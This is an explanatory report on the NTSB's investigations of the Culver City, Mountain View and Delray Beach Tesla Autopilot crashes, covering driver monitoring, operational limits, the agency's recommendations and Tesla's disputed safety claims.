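# The NTSB's investigations of Tesla Autopilot crashes: Mountain View, Culver City and Delray Beach

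## The two agencies, Autopilot and the three crashes

Between January 2018 and March 2019, three Tesla cars crashed while running on Autopilot, the company's system for automated steering and speed control. In Culver City, California, a Model S drove into the back of a parked fire truck without injuring anyone. In Mountain View, California, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Model X hit a highway barrier. In Delray Beach, Florida, Jeremy Banner died when his Model 3 went under the trailer of a crossing truck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined all three crashes. It concluded that the drivers had relied on Autopilot too much and that Autopilot's design had let them stop watching the road. It asked for better driver monitoring and limits on where such systems can run. Tesla held the drivers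 responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator with the power to order recalls, at first declined to act.

These three crashes are half of the six cases covered by the NTSB's web page *Partial Automation Investigations*, which the agency updated in April 2026. The earliest of the six is a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot also hit a crossing truck. The two latest, in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024, led the NTSB to criticize Ford's system.

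### What each agency can do

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent in 1974. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says that it must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country but only "select" highway crashes. Its Tesla cases are therefore a small, selected group and can't be used to estimate how often Autopilot crashes. For each case the agency determines a probable cause, which is its formal statement of why the crash happened, and issues safety recommendations to whoever could prevent another. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients. It cannot regulate vehicles or start an enforcement action, so a carmaker that ignores a recommendation faces no penalty from the NTSB. The 1974 law also authorized it to assess how well other government agencies protect transport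 safety. It did so in the Delray Beach case, where it listed a failing of NHTSA among the contributing factors.

NHTSA holds the legal powers that the NTSB lacks. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, it may issue vehicle safety standards and require manufacturers to recall vehicles that do not meet them or that have a safety defect. It does not approve vehicles before manufacture (Congressional Research Service, 2021) or inspect them before they go on sale. Manufacturers must certify that their cars meet the federal standards, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. A new driver-assistance feature can therefore reach the public without a federal agency having examined it. NHTSA can then demand a recall, its strongest tool, if it believes that a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

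The NTSB's reports and probable causes do not determine who should pay for a crash. By regulation, its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and it does not assign fault or blame. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a federal court in Washington State struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. However, the NTSB's own rule, quoted in a newsletter by the law firm Alan Armstrong Law, permits the use in court of investigators' factual reports. In a suit like the one Huang's family brought against Tesla and the State of California, a jury may therefore see the investigators' factual findings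 but not the Board's conclusion about what caused the crash.

### Level 2 and the two parts of Autopilot

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation). Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the NTSB also calls partial automation. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver is still responsible for the car and must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times.

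The NTSB's report on Culver City, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), describes the two main components of Autopilot in these years. One of them, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, handles speed. It uses a camera and radar to detect any vehicle ahead in the same lane. If there is none, it holds the speed the driver has set. If there is a slower one, it follows at a time gap the driver has also chosen. Once that vehicle leaves the lane, the car speeds up again toward the set speed. Drivers want this acceleration on an open road, but it made matters worse in the last seconds of both California crashes.

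Autosteer keeps the car in the center of its lane, using the camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors to detect lane markings and vehicles ahead. It works only when the cruise control is already on. It judges whether the driver is still supervising by measuring the small turning force that hands put on the steering wheel. Tesla's owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads and required a fully attentive driver.

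The cars also had two collision-avoidance systems, which the NTSB treats separately from Autopilot. Forward collision warning sounds an alarm and shows an alert when a crash looks likely, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. Drivers can easily miss the distinction because the cruise control also routinely brakes for traffic. Tesla's manual told owners that the cruise control "is not a collision warning or avoidance system."

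### Culver City, January 22, 2018

At about 8:40 on a Monday morning, an unoccupied fire truck was parked diagonally across the leftmost southbound lane of Interstate 405, a carpool lane, with its emergency lights flashing. It was there because of a crash in the northbound lanes. A highway patrol car, also with its lights on, was on the left shoulder.

The driver of the Tesla, a 2014 Model S, was a 47-year-old man on a 30-mile commute to Los Angeles. About halfway through the drive, he entered the carpool lane and turned Autopilot on. He told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he never saw the fire truck.

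According to the car's data, the Tesla sped up from 9 to 18 mph in heavy traffic between 15 and 8 seconds before impact, 30 to 46 feet behind another vehicle. From 7 to 4 seconds before impact, it traveled at a steady 21 mph behind a different vehicle, which the driver remembered as a large SUV or a pickup. That vehicle was slowing, and the gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet. Three to four seconds before impact, the lead vehicle changed lanes to the right to get around the fire truck.

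With no vehicle left to follow, the cruise control accelerated the Tesla toward its set speed of 80 mph, though the driver recalled setting it to 65, the speed limit. The car went from 21 to 31 mph in about three seconds as it headed toward the truck. The forward collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 feet from the truck. Automatic emergency braking never activated, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

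The NTSB calls this a cut-out scenario, in which a vehicle ahead quickly leaves the lane and reveals something stationary in front of it. The Tesla's sensors were tracking the SUV or pickup, and the truck came into clear view only after the lane change. The system then had 3 to 4 seconds to detect the truck and classify it as a threat. Stationary objects are also difficult to handle because signs, barriers and parked cars along the road reflect radar too, and a car that braked hard for each of them would be dangerous. Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree before acting, and that a complex or unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent classification. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but leads to slower or missed reactions to real obstacles. A fire truck parked at an angle is a plausible example of an unusual shape, although investigators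 had no camera data to check this.

Other carmakers had the same trouble. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, included cut-outs in a 2018 evaluation of ten models, including the Model S, and described them as challenging because the car must react so fast to a vehicle that suddenly appears. Several models handled a stationary vehicle inadequately. Tesla's manual warned owners that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, when the vehicle they were following moved out of the way. That nearly describes the Culver City crash, though the Model S in that crash was traveling at less than half that speed when its view ahead cleared.

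A human driver had a much easier task, because the truck's lights were flashing and the Tesla, starting at 21 mph, covered roughly 115 to 145 feet between the lane change and the impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or at least made it less severe.

### Mountain View, March 23, 2018

Two months later, on a Friday morning, Walter Huang, 38, was driving to work at Apple in a 2017 Model X, having just dropped his child at school. At 9:27 he was heading south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane. The lane to his left was an exit for State Route 85. Where the two lanes separated, white lines marked off a widening triangle of pavement called a gore area, where nobody is supposed to drive. A concrete barrier stood at its far end.

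The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* reproduces the NTSB's preliminary account of the final seconds. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes, with the cruise control set to 75 mph on a 65 mph road. Eight seconds before impact, the Tesla was following another vehicle at about 65 mph. At seven seconds it began to steer left, still behind that vehicle, and at four seconds it was no longer following anything. Over the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph, and the data showed no braking or evasive steering. The system did not detect Huang's hands on the wheel in the last six seconds.

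By its public meeting in February 2020, the NTSB had refined this sequence and put the leftward steering at 5.9 seconds before impact, some 560 feet from the barrier, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020). Wagman's *Tesla crash* (2020) reports from the same meeting that Autosteer was tracking the lines on both sides of its lane until about five seconds before impact. It then lost them and began to follow lines leading left, into the gore. At 3.5 seconds, with the car near the middle of the gore, it registered a line on the right with high confidence. From then on it tracked the two broad white lines that bound the gore, much as it would track the edges of a lane. The vehicle ahead had dropped out of detection just before, so the cruise control was accelerating toward 75 mph, as it ordinarily would.

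NTSB staff could not determine why the car first turned left, but suggested a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead. Video might have answered the question, but The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that the crash had wrecked the computer that held it. Investigators drove the route two days after the crash. ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* (2020) reports that the left-hand line of Huang's lane faded there and that the Model X had followed a bolder one.

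Neither collision-avoidance system responded. They were not designed to detect the kind of safety hardware in front of the barrier, and NHTSA did not require this capability.

Huang's family said he had complained that Autopilot steered toward that barrier on several occasions, the last of them four days before he died. Because the family is suing Tesla, their claim needs support, and the car's data provided some. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports the NTSB's finding that Autopilot had steered left toward the same area days before the crash and that Huang had corrected it in time. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) likewise describes vehicle data in which Huang corrected the steering on earlier trips.

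This history counts against both the driver and the system. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said at the 2020 meeting that a driver who knew about the problem might have been more vigilant at that spot. But an error that recurs in one place also suggests a weakness in how Autosteer handled that stretch of road. Unusual light on a single morning would not explain the earlier errors well.

Huang probably failed to catch the error this time because of his phone. Records from his iPhone showed that a strategy game, Three Kingdoms, was active and in the foreground during the drive. He had played it on his way to work every day that week. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Autopilot feature questioned in deadly South Bay crash, NTSB report says* noted that investigators could not determine how engaged he was with the game at the moment of the collision, so the NTSB found that the game "likely" distracted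 him.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the impact speed as about 71 mph. The Model X spun, its front end tore away, and two other cars hit it. Bystanders pulled Huang out before fire from the broken battery reached him, but he died in the hospital of blunt-force injuries.

An NTSB investigator, Thomas Barth, told the Board that Huang would likely have survived if the barrier's crash cushion had been working. A crash cushion is a long metal assembly that collapses like a telescope when a car hits its nose, so that the car slows over several feet instead of stopping abruptly against concrete. This one had already collapsed on March 12, 11 days before Huang's crash, when a Toyota Prius entered the same gore and hit it at more than 75 mph. The Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the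 aorta. *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019), the NTSB's report on the cushion, compares the two collisions. The Prius was going faster than the Tesla, but its driver experienced much lower forces because the working cushion spread the stop over a longer time. The cars were different, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap in outcomes is very large.

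The repair was delayed first because the California Highway Patrol officers who attended the Prius crash did not tell Caltrans, the state transportation department, about the damage. Two Caltrans workers came across the flattened cushion on March 20. Their supervisor had them put out cones and a barricade and looked for a replacement, but the local depot had none. Storm patrols took up the next two days, and he needed approval from higher up to take a spare unit from a neighboring depot because those units were meant for other sites. The crew was off work on the day of Huang's crash. Caltrans installed the new cushion on March 26.

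Caltrans's own manual allowed one week for such a repair. The job was finished two weeks after the Prius crash but only six days after Caltrans found the damage, so the patrol's failure to report it caused more of the delay than the repair crew did. The site's history reflects worse on Caltrans. The cushion had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left-hand exit in the district, and in November 2015 someone died there when it had been out of order for more than 45 days. Vehicles had hit the cushion at least five times in three years, and another hit it two months after Huang did, so cars clearly strayed into the gore with or without Autopilot.

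### Delray Beach, March 1, 2019

Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving a 2018 Model 3 south on US Highway 441 at 6:17 in the morning. Unlike the two California freeways, this road was open to cross traffic. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a truck coming out of a farm's private driveway on Banner's right. The truck driver meant to cross the southbound lanes and turn left to go north. He slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, then pulled across the highway at about 11 mph.

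Banner switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before the collision, according to the preliminary findings cited in Consumer Reports' *Tesla Driver in Fatal March Crash Was Using Autopilot, NTSB Says*. The final report put his speed at 69 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). At that speed, a car travels about 1,000 feet in 10 seconds. Claims Journal gave the speed limit as 55 mph. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

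Neither Banner nor the car braked. The Model 3 struck the left side of the trailer just behind its midpoint and passed underneath, and the trailer sheared off the car's roof. The car coasted another 1,680 feet and stopped in the median. The truck driver was unhurt.

Footage from a security camera and the Tesla's forward-facing camera showed the truck moving along the driveway and across the highway in front of Banner. In its final brief (2020), copied in the AI Incident Database, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it, and that the collision-avoidance systems did not activate because of the limits of their design. Federal tests of such systems at the time covered rear-end crashes at up to about 45 mph but not crossing traffic.

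The fatal 2016 crash at Williston happened in nearly the same way. A Tesla on Autopilot struck a truck crossing the highway, and its roof was torn off under the trailer. The NTSB then asked Tesla to prevent Autopilot from running on roads it wasn't designed for. The agency judged that US 441 was such a road, but Banner could still turn on Autopilot there in the Model 3.

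## The NTSB's case: Autopilot's design let drivers stop watching

The NTSB worked out its case against Autopilot before any of the three crashes, while investigating the 2016 Williston crash. In Williston, a Model S hit a crossing truck at 74 mph on US Highway 27A.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that Autopilot ran for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The longest stretch without his hands detected on the wheel lasted almost six minutes. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but the Tesla driver neither braked nor steered.

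The investigation led the NTSB to make two recommendations to six makers of Level 2 cars: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. It asked them to build in limits so that a system would run only in the conditions it was designed for (H-17-41), and to improve driver monitoring, with alerts when the driver's attention lapsed (H-17-42). It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had built in the limits (H-17-38).

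### Why the NTSB distrusts human supervision

At Level 2 the driver's job changes from driving to watching a machine drive. The Williston report cites research going back to 1993 showing that people are bad at passive watching. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a letter on proposed rules for automated driving, adds that users become complacent when a system behaves reliably for a long time, and may not respond when it needs help. Drivers could therefore supervise a more reliable system less closely, because they have less reason to expect an error. Beene and Levin (2020), in *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*, quote the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, on a system that "almost kind of always works, except when it doesn't."

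If the NTSB is right about this, instructions to pay attention won't be enough, and the car has to check whether the driver is following them. Autopilot checked by measuring steering torque. The NTSB objects that driving is mainly visual, and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Ensar Becic, the agency's human performance expert, told the 2020 meeting that torque was "a poor surrogate measure," the Associated Press reported. The Williston report lists Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Audi, BMW and Volvo models that also used it. But the 2018 Cadillac CT6 already had an alternative, a small infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head.

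The Mountain View crash provides the best evidence against using steering-wheel torque to measure a driver's attention. In the last minute before the crash, the car detected Walter Huang's hands three times, for a total of 34 seconds, according to KQED. ISHN, a safety trade publication, reported that the car had given two visual alerts and one audible alert, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. Over the whole drive, Beene and Levin wrote, the car detected his hands about two-thirds of the time. By Autopilot's measure, Huang was a far better supervisor than the Williston driver, but he had a game open on his phone and did nothing when the car steered out of its lane.

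### How long a driver could let go

Tesla told investigators that the alert timing in the Culver City car depended on speed and traffic. On a divided highway above 45 mph, the first visual warning came after 3 minutes without detectable torque if the car was following another vehicle, and after 2 minutes if the lane ahead was clear. Between 8 and 25 mph, it came after 10 minutes. (The Williston report gives the slow range as 8 to 45 mph for an earlier version of the software.) If the driver didn't respond, an audible warning followed 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that. Five seconds later, the car sounded a third warning and began slowing to a stop.

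A driver following another car at 65 mph could therefore go 3 minutes 30 seconds, or about 3.8 miles, without touching the wheel before the Tesla slowed down. Any detected torque canceled the warnings and reset the count, so a brief touch every few minutes was enough to keep Autopilot running indefinitely.

In the Williston car, Autopilot could take up to 5 minutes to give its first warning at high speed, and at 45 mph or below it gave none unless the car was rounding a sharp enough curve. Tesla had already shortened these intervals in a September 2016 update, which also disabled Autopilot for a time after three warnings. The Culver City car displayed four visual alerts in the 14 minutes before it crashed and Autopilot stayed on, so either visual alerts did not count toward that limit or the rule had changed.

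The Williston report describes a stricter United Nations regulation, due to take effect in Europe in early 2018, that required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled shutoff after one minute, or about a mile at 65 mph. Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator’s ‘Misguided’ Approach* (2020) reports the NTSB's finding that Tesla issued alerts within 15 seconds in Europe. Tesla therefore used longer intervals in the United States by choice, not because of a technical limit.

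The NTSB found that the Culver City driver had Autopilot on for 29 minutes 4 seconds of his commute, and that the system detected his hands for 78 seconds of that, or about 4 percent. For the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, it detected no torque on the steering wheel. The car had dropped below 25 mph in traffic during that time, so the 10-minute allowance applied and no new warning was due.

Torque data can understate contact with the wheel. The driver said he kept a light touch on the wheel while resting his hand on his knee, and that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he held the wheel, which would discourage a firmer grip. But other evidence suggests he was not watching the road. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or other device in his left hand. The driver denied using his phone, and the records rule out calls and texts but not app use.

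### Roads that the manual ruled out

The NTSB argued that Tesla knew enough to limit where Autopilot could run. Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer was for roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. Its cars could identify the type of road using GPS, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs. Tesla's software already used this information to cap the cruising speed on some roads, and after Williston it used road type to adjust the timing of alerts. Yet drivers could turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough. The NTSB concluded that a risk of misuse would remain as long as drivers, rather than the car's software, controlled where the system could run.

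A limit on where Autopilot could run would also have to exclude the right roads. Tesla's software classed US 27A as a "preferred" road, on which Autopilot could cruise at up to 90 mph, even though trucks could turn across it. A limit based on that category would have let Autopilot run at Williston. The manual was not perfectly clear either. One of its warnings allowed Autosteer on "highways and limited-access roads," and Board member Christopher Hart pointed out in a statement attached to the Williston report that US 27A is arguably a highway.

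### The three probable causes

The NTSB found both driver overreliance and a design failing by Tesla in all three crashes, but it placed these findings differently in its formal statements.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Culver City | The driver's inattention and overreliance; an Autopilot design that let the driver disengage; use of the system against Tesla's guidance and warnings | None listed |
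| Mountain View | Autopilot steering into the gore area because of its limitations; the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction (likely from a phone game) and overreliance | Ineffective driver monitoring; for the severity of the injuries, the broken crash cushion, which the highway patrol had not reported and Caltrans had not repaired in time |
| Delray Beach | The truck driver's failure to yield; the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | A design that let the driver disengage; Tesla's failure to limit where the system could run; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying such limits |

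The NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause only for the Culver City crash. Mountain View is the only case in which it named an action by Autopilot, steering out of the lane, as a cause.

In its Delray Beach statement, the NTSB extended blame furthest beyond the drivers. At Culver City it had listed among the causes the driver's use of Autopilot contrary to Tesla's guidance, but here it faulted Tesla for making such use possible. It also faulted NHTSA for not carrying out recommendation H-17-38. The Associated Press article *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* called this an unusual step.

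The evidence of overreliance is much weaker for Delray Beach than for Culver City. According to the Associated Press, Jeremy Banner turned on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. From about two seconds after that, the car detected no hands on the wheel. The NTSB inferred that he had disengaged from driving "likely due to overreliance." Letting go so soon after turning on Autosteer suggests that he trusted it, but a driver can look away for ten seconds in any car, so these few seconds aren't enough to establish whether Autopilot was the reason.

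### Which remedy could have helped

**Culver City.** Limiting Autopilot by road type would have made no difference, because Tesla considered divided highways such as Interstate 405 suitable for it. Better monitoring might have helped. By the time of the NTSB's 2019 report, Tesla had changed the software to warn after 2 minutes at speeds below 25 mph. On that schedule, the driver would have seen an alert about 100 seconds before impact. If the later warnings had kept their old spacing and he had ignored them all, the car would have begun to slow 30 seconds or so after that alert. But he probably wouldn't have ignored them. Earlier in the trip, the system had detected his hands only briefly between alerts, and another brief touch would have reset the count without making him watch the road for the next minute and a half. A monitor that tracked his eyes would have been more likely to keep his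 attention on the road.

**Mountain View.** US 101 is also a freeway, so restricting Autopilot by road type would not have prevented its use there. The NTSB's idea of an operational design domain includes clear lane markings, and the markings at the gore were faded. But to enforce that condition, the car would have had to detect that it was following the wrong lines, and it had registered one of them with high confidence. A torque timer would not have helped either, because the car last detected Huang's hands about six seconds before the crash, well within even Europe's 15-second limit. The remaining options are a monitor aimed at the driver's face or a phone that locks its games while the car is moving.

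Systems that monitor a driver's eyes with a camera can have the same reset problem as Autopilot, which monitored hands on the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that drivers could reset the distraction timer in Ford's gaze-based system with a brief glance at the road.

The case for operational limits is strong in the Delray Beach crash. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* reports that the NTSB counted about 34 intersections and private driveways along five miles of the highway. At his speed, Banner would have passed one of these entry points roughly every eight seconds. Tesla told investigators that Autopilot's vision system did not consistently track the truck as an object or a threat. If Autosteer had been unavailable on such a road, Banner would have had to steer for himself,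 and he would probably have been looking ahead. That is a guess about what he would have done, and the truck would have pulled out in front of him either way.

Monitoring steering-wheel torque could not have saved Banner. Tesla told the NTSB that about 8 seconds without hands on the wheel was too short to trigger a warning, and it would also have been too short under the European rule. A camera system that issued alerts within a few seconds might have caught a long look away from the road in that time, but investigators did not establish where he was looking.

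H-17-41 therefore applies mainly to Delray Beach and Williston, where trucks crossed the cars' paths, and H-17-42 mainly to the two California crashes. Even in those two, carmakers would have had to meet H-17-42 with something better than a shorter torque timer, and the NTSB left the choice of technology to them.

### The objection that an attentive driver would have been safe

The NTSB accepts much of the obvious objection to its case, that Autopilot's design would not have mattered if the drivers had followed Tesla's instructions. Its findings about attentive drivers at Culver City and Delray Beach support that objection. Huang had also corrected the same steering error on earlier trips.

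The NTSB's answer is that a carmaker must design for the drivers it can expect to have. At the 2020 meeting, according to Wagman, Landsberg said it is "pretty foreseeable" that someone will have a problem with a system that has known bugs, and that Tesla had responded by pointing to its warnings. Hart had made the argument in more detail in 2017, writing that few owners read the manual and that those who do may forget it or test how far the car can go. He added that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to think they don't need to pay attention.

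The Culver City driver's account supports part of this. He told investigators that he had received the manual but never read it, and had learned the system from a Tesla salesman. But he also said the name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. Huang, if his family's account is right, knew that Autopilot steered toward that barrier. Neither man seems to have been misled about what his car could do. This weakens Hart's point about the name but supports the NTSB's broader argument, because if drivers who know the limits still stop watching, more warnings in the manual are unlikely to change much.

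Stricter enforcement has risks too. Autopilot's final response to an unresponsive driver was to stop in its lane, and Hart warned that a car stopped on a fast road risks a serious collision. The NTSB also could not say whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. In its Williston report, it concluded that answering this would require reliable data on the miles people drove with such systems on, and it asked NHTSA to make carmakers report those miles. The NTSB's argument about Autopilot's design doesn't depend on the answer, since a system that prevents crashes overall may still have a flaw worth fixing, but the answer would matter to a regulator deciding how urgent the fix is.

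### The nine Mountain View recommendations

The NTSB issued nine new recommendations with its Mountain View findings in February 2020. None were addressed to Tesla, but the Board repeated the two it had made to the company in 2017, which Tesla had not answered. NHTSA's reply letter to the NTSB (NHTSA, 2020) reproduces the four new recommendations addressed to NHTSA, and Insurance Journal lists all nine.

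To NHTSA:

- H-20-1: Expand the tests of forward collision avoidance in the New Car Assessment Program, the agency's safety ratings for new cars, to cover common obstacles. These include traffic safety hardware, vehicles crossing the road, and other vehicle shapes and objects that drivers meet on highways.
- H-20-2: Evaluate Teslas with Autopilot to determine whether the system's limitations, the foreseeability of driver misuse and the ability to use it outside its operational design domain pose an unreasonable risk to safety. If the evaluation finds defects, use the agency's enforcement powers to make Tesla correct them.
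- H-20-3: Work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 vehicles. The standards should minimize driver disengagement, prevent automation complacency and take foreseeable misuse into account.
- H-20-4: Once those standards exist, require every new passenger vehicle with Level 2 automation to have a driver monitoring system that meets them.

To the other recipients:

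- SAE International: Work with NHTSA on the same monitoring standards.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator (two recommendations): Make employers more aware of the need for strict phone policies for drivers, and take more enforcement action against those that ignore distracted driving.
- Apple, Google, HTC, Lenovo, LG, Motorola, Nokia, Samsung and Sony: Build in a lock, on by default, that disables distracting functions while a vehicle is moving but still allows emergency use.
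- Apple, as Huang's employer: Ban nonemergency use of phones and other portable devices by staff and contractors who are driving on company business or using company devices.

Recommendation H-20-1 addresses the gap in collision avoidance common to the Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes. H-20-2 frames the argument about foreseeable misuse in terms of NHTSA's legal test, unreasonable risk to safety. H-20-4 would have turned the voluntary request in H-17-42 into a requirement for every carmaker, including one that did not reply to the NTSB's letters.

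## Tesla's case, and its removal from the Mountain View investigation

Tesla argues that drivers remain responsible when using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It tells owners to stay attentive, and the car prompts them when it stops detecting their hands, so Tesla holds a driver who ignores both responsible for a resulting crash. Tesla also holds that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, and that a carmaker should publish safety data at once instead of waiting for investigators. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), a timeline of the public dispute over Walter Huang's death, reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told CBS that Autopilot had worked in Huang's car as Tesla described it, which was as a hands-on system that could not drive itself. Musk said it would "never be perfect" but thought it could eventually cut accidents by a factor of 10.

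Like Tesla, the NTSB expects a Level 2 driver to supervise, and it found driver inattention in all three crashes. But Musk's remark about Huang's car is hard to accept in full, because the car's lane-keeping system had steered it out of its lane.

### The warnings before Huang's crash

On March 30, 2018, a week after the crash, Tesla wrote that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning "earlier in the drive" and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. On April 10, Tesla argued that the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so."

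According to the NTSB's preliminary report, all three alerts from the final stretch of Autopilot use came more than 15 minutes before the crash, so they fell in roughly the first four minutes of that stretch. Huang had also used Autopilot three other times on the 32-minute trip, according to the report as quoted by Electrek (2018), so the "several" alerts Tesla mentioned may include some from those periods.

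Tesla's first statement was accurate but vague. The second was misleading, because many readers would have taken it to mean that Huang ignored warnings as the barrier approached. The alerts were prompts to hold the wheel, unrelated to the barrier. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*, was struck that the car was silent as it drove into the concrete. The earlier alerts are evidence that Huang knew he was supposed to keep his hands on the wheel, but not that he disregarded a warning of danger.

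### The 40 percent claim

Tesla's first post about the crash, on March 27, cited a government finding that Autopilot had reduced crash rates by 40 percent. Tesla repeated the figure on April 12 and attributed it to "a comprehensive study" by NHTSA.

NHTSA had published the figure in January 2017, when it closed its own investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash. It used Tesla's records for 43,781 cars to compare how often airbags deployed before and after the cars received Autosteer. There were 86 deployments in 64.8 million miles before and 192 in 235.9 million miles after, so the rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles.

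Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, asked for the underlying data and had to sue the Department of Transportation to get it, 641 days after the request. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that a large share of the "before" mileage was missing. A before-and-after comparison needs each car's odometer reading at the moment it received Autosteer. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it. The two matched, and so gave the exact mileage, for only 5,714 cars, or 13 percent. NHTSA mishandled two other large groups:

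- For 14,260 cars, there was no reading from before installation. NHTSA counted no "before" miles for these cars but still counted their 15 "before" airbag deployments.
- For 8,881 cars, there was a gap between the two readings. NHTSA left out the miles in the gap, which came to 2.6 times the "before" miles that it did count for this group, but included all 36 "before" deployments.

Leaving out miles while keeping the crashes inflates a crash rate, and here it inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate. For the second group, NHTSA's method gives 36 deployments in 22.7 million miles before installation, or about 1.6 per million. If all of the roughly 59 million missing miles came before installation, the true rate was about 0.44, lower than the 0.71 that NHTSA's method gives for the same cars afterward. Based on these data, the true "before" rate could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.6.

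Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the deployment rate rose by 59 percent after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. The firm said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy, and its statistical model gave the odd result that cars driven farther were less likely to have a deployment. The records also left out any car scrapped before Autosteer became available, which could make the earlier period look safer than it was.

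Both comparisons include all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on, so neither isolates its effect. Some of the "before" miles also predate automatic emergency braking, which could have reduced crashes on its own. Insurance records offer a little support for Tesla. The Highway Loss Data Institute, whose results the firm cites, found 13 percent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

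In April 2018 Tesla was quoting a published NHTSA finding, and the analysis that undermined it did not appear until ten months later. But Tesla had supplied the records with the missing mileage, and some safety experts were already calling its use of the figure misleading. By May 2018 NHTSA was describing its own assessment as "cursory."

Tesla's other statistic was also weak. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reproduces the company's April 12 statement in full. In it, Tesla gave one death per 320 million miles for cars with Autopilot hardware, against one per 86 million miles for all US vehicles, and concluded that its drivers were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. The Tesla figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off. Those cars were also only a few years old and expensive, while the national figure covers vehicles of every age and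 price. The difference could therefore come from the cars' construction or from who drove them.

### How the party system works

The NTSB often needs technical help from the company whose product it is investigating, especially when that product is an automated car. According to the NTSB's letter on automated driving rules, the standard crash recorder in its recent cases had not captured whether the automation was on or what it had detected. That information was in the manufacturers' proprietary data, and investigators could not buy a tool to read it independently.

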